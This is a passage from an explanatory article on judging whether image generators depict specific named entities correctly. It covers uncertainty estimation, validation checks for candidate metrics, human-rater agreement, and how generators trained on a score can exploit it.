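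The metric's uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of entities as well as the number of pictures. A thousand pictures of ten palaces are weak evidence about palaces in general, because a generator that doesn't know a building will probably get it wrong every time. One remedy is to draw entities at random from the benchmark, with repeats, keeping all the pictures of each one, then recompute the score many times and report how much it varies. Each round should also redraw the human-labelled sample, as Fiedler does, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in the correction.

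Benchmark prompts go out of date. For *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected over 31,000 prompts from social-media posts about a new OpenAI image model. On their picture-editing tasks, the relative gap between the strongest model and the best open one was 3.2 times as large as on an older benchmark, which had understated a difference that people could see. Changes of identity were among users' most common complaints. Social-media prompts probably favour famous subjects, though, so a benchmark would need to add obscure ones.

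### Checks that any candidate should pass

A developer can test a new metric before trusting it. None of these checks needs a new image generator, and several need only photographs.

| Check | What to do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigned captions | Shuffle the prompts among the pictures, then shuffle again only among prompts that name the same kind of thing | The score falls sharply both times |
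| Real photographs | Score photographs of the entity that the metric hasn't used as references | They score near the top, and no generator beats them |
| Lookalikes | Score photographs of similar buildings against the original name | They pass on presence and fail on identity |
| Hidden evidence | Cover the building with fog or a parked bus | The answer changes to "cannot tell" |
| Written names | Add a plaque with the right name to the wrong building | It still fails |
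| Informed raters | Compare the verdicts with those of people who have the reference photographs | The metric agrees with a rater about as often as two raters agree with each other |

The metric has to be tested on both real photographs, which it should pass, and lookalikes, which it should fail, because a metric that gave every image the same result would still be right on all of one set.

For the full peacock prompt, one can substitute a composite for a real photograph by pasting a photographed peacock into a photograph of the building, either in front of the façade or partly hidden behind a corner of it. The correct answers for both identity and binding are then known in advance.

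The lookalikes should be hard to distinguish from the real entity, such as buildings from the same square and period, or photographs of the right building with the windows changed. There should also be many of them, because a metric that rejects all of 100 lookalikes could still have a true error rate as high as 3 percent.

Checking a metric against human ratings is the most expensive test and the easiest to get wrong. Raters agreed only weakly when they scored entities on *KITTEN*'s five-point scale, and agreed even less in *ANCHOR*'s comparison of generators, with a coefficient of 0.12 where 1 is perfect. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute part of this to each person seeing only some of the pictures. A metric can't be shown to agree with people better than they agree with each other, so the test needs narrow questions, such as "Which of these buildings is this?"

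### What happens when generators train on the score?

Developers often train generators to raise a score, and the score may then stop measuring what it did before. In a small experiment in *ANCHOR*, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to score higher on ImageReward, a model that learned from 137,000 human judgements to predict how well people will think a picture fits its caption. They also used a language model to pick out the caption's key words and gave those words about 20 percent more weight.

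| Version | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.0251 |
| Trained on ImageReward | 0.0249 |
| Extra weight on key words | 0.0624 |
| Both | 0.0664 |

Training on the ImageReward score alone left it unchanged, and nearly all of the gain came from the weighting. People preferred the combined version to the original for 102 of 185 captions, or 55 percent. Chance alone would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that human ratings rose too. A second automatic score also went up, which the researchers take as a sign that the training hadn't merely exploited ImageReward. But that score also predicts people's preferences, so it may share ImageReward's weaknesses.

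On captions about famous people, ImageReward rose from 0.6060 to 0.6072, while the similarity between the generated face and a photograph of the person fell from 0.339 to 0.332. Both changes are tiny, but a score that predicts preferences is unlikely to change much when a face looks less like the person it is meant to show.

LAFITE, which trained for high CLIP similarity, is a clearer warning, because it beat Stable Diffusion on CLIPScore but not in human ratings.

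The results of training on an entity metric would depend heavily on the judge's specificity. Suppose the generator that draws 20 percent of obscure buildings correctly is rewarded for every picture the judge passes. With a specificity of 0.95, about 80 percent of the rewarded pictures show the right building. With a specificity of 0.40, only 25 percent do, so the generator would mostly be learning to draw wrong buildings that pass.

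The generator could also learn shortcuts. It might always draw the front view that matches the reference photographs, leave out the peacock if it blocks the façade, or add a plaque with the name. Several of the checks above target these shortcuts, but a developer can't list every one beforehand.

A fair test would train the generator with one judge and one set of entities, then evaluate it on new entities with a different judge and informed human raters. If the score rises by 30 points and the human rating by 5, most of the gain came from exploiting the metric. This can't be detected from the values of se and sp measured before training, because training favours wrong pictures that the judge accepts, which lowers the judge's specificity on that generator. People therefore have to label a new sample after training.
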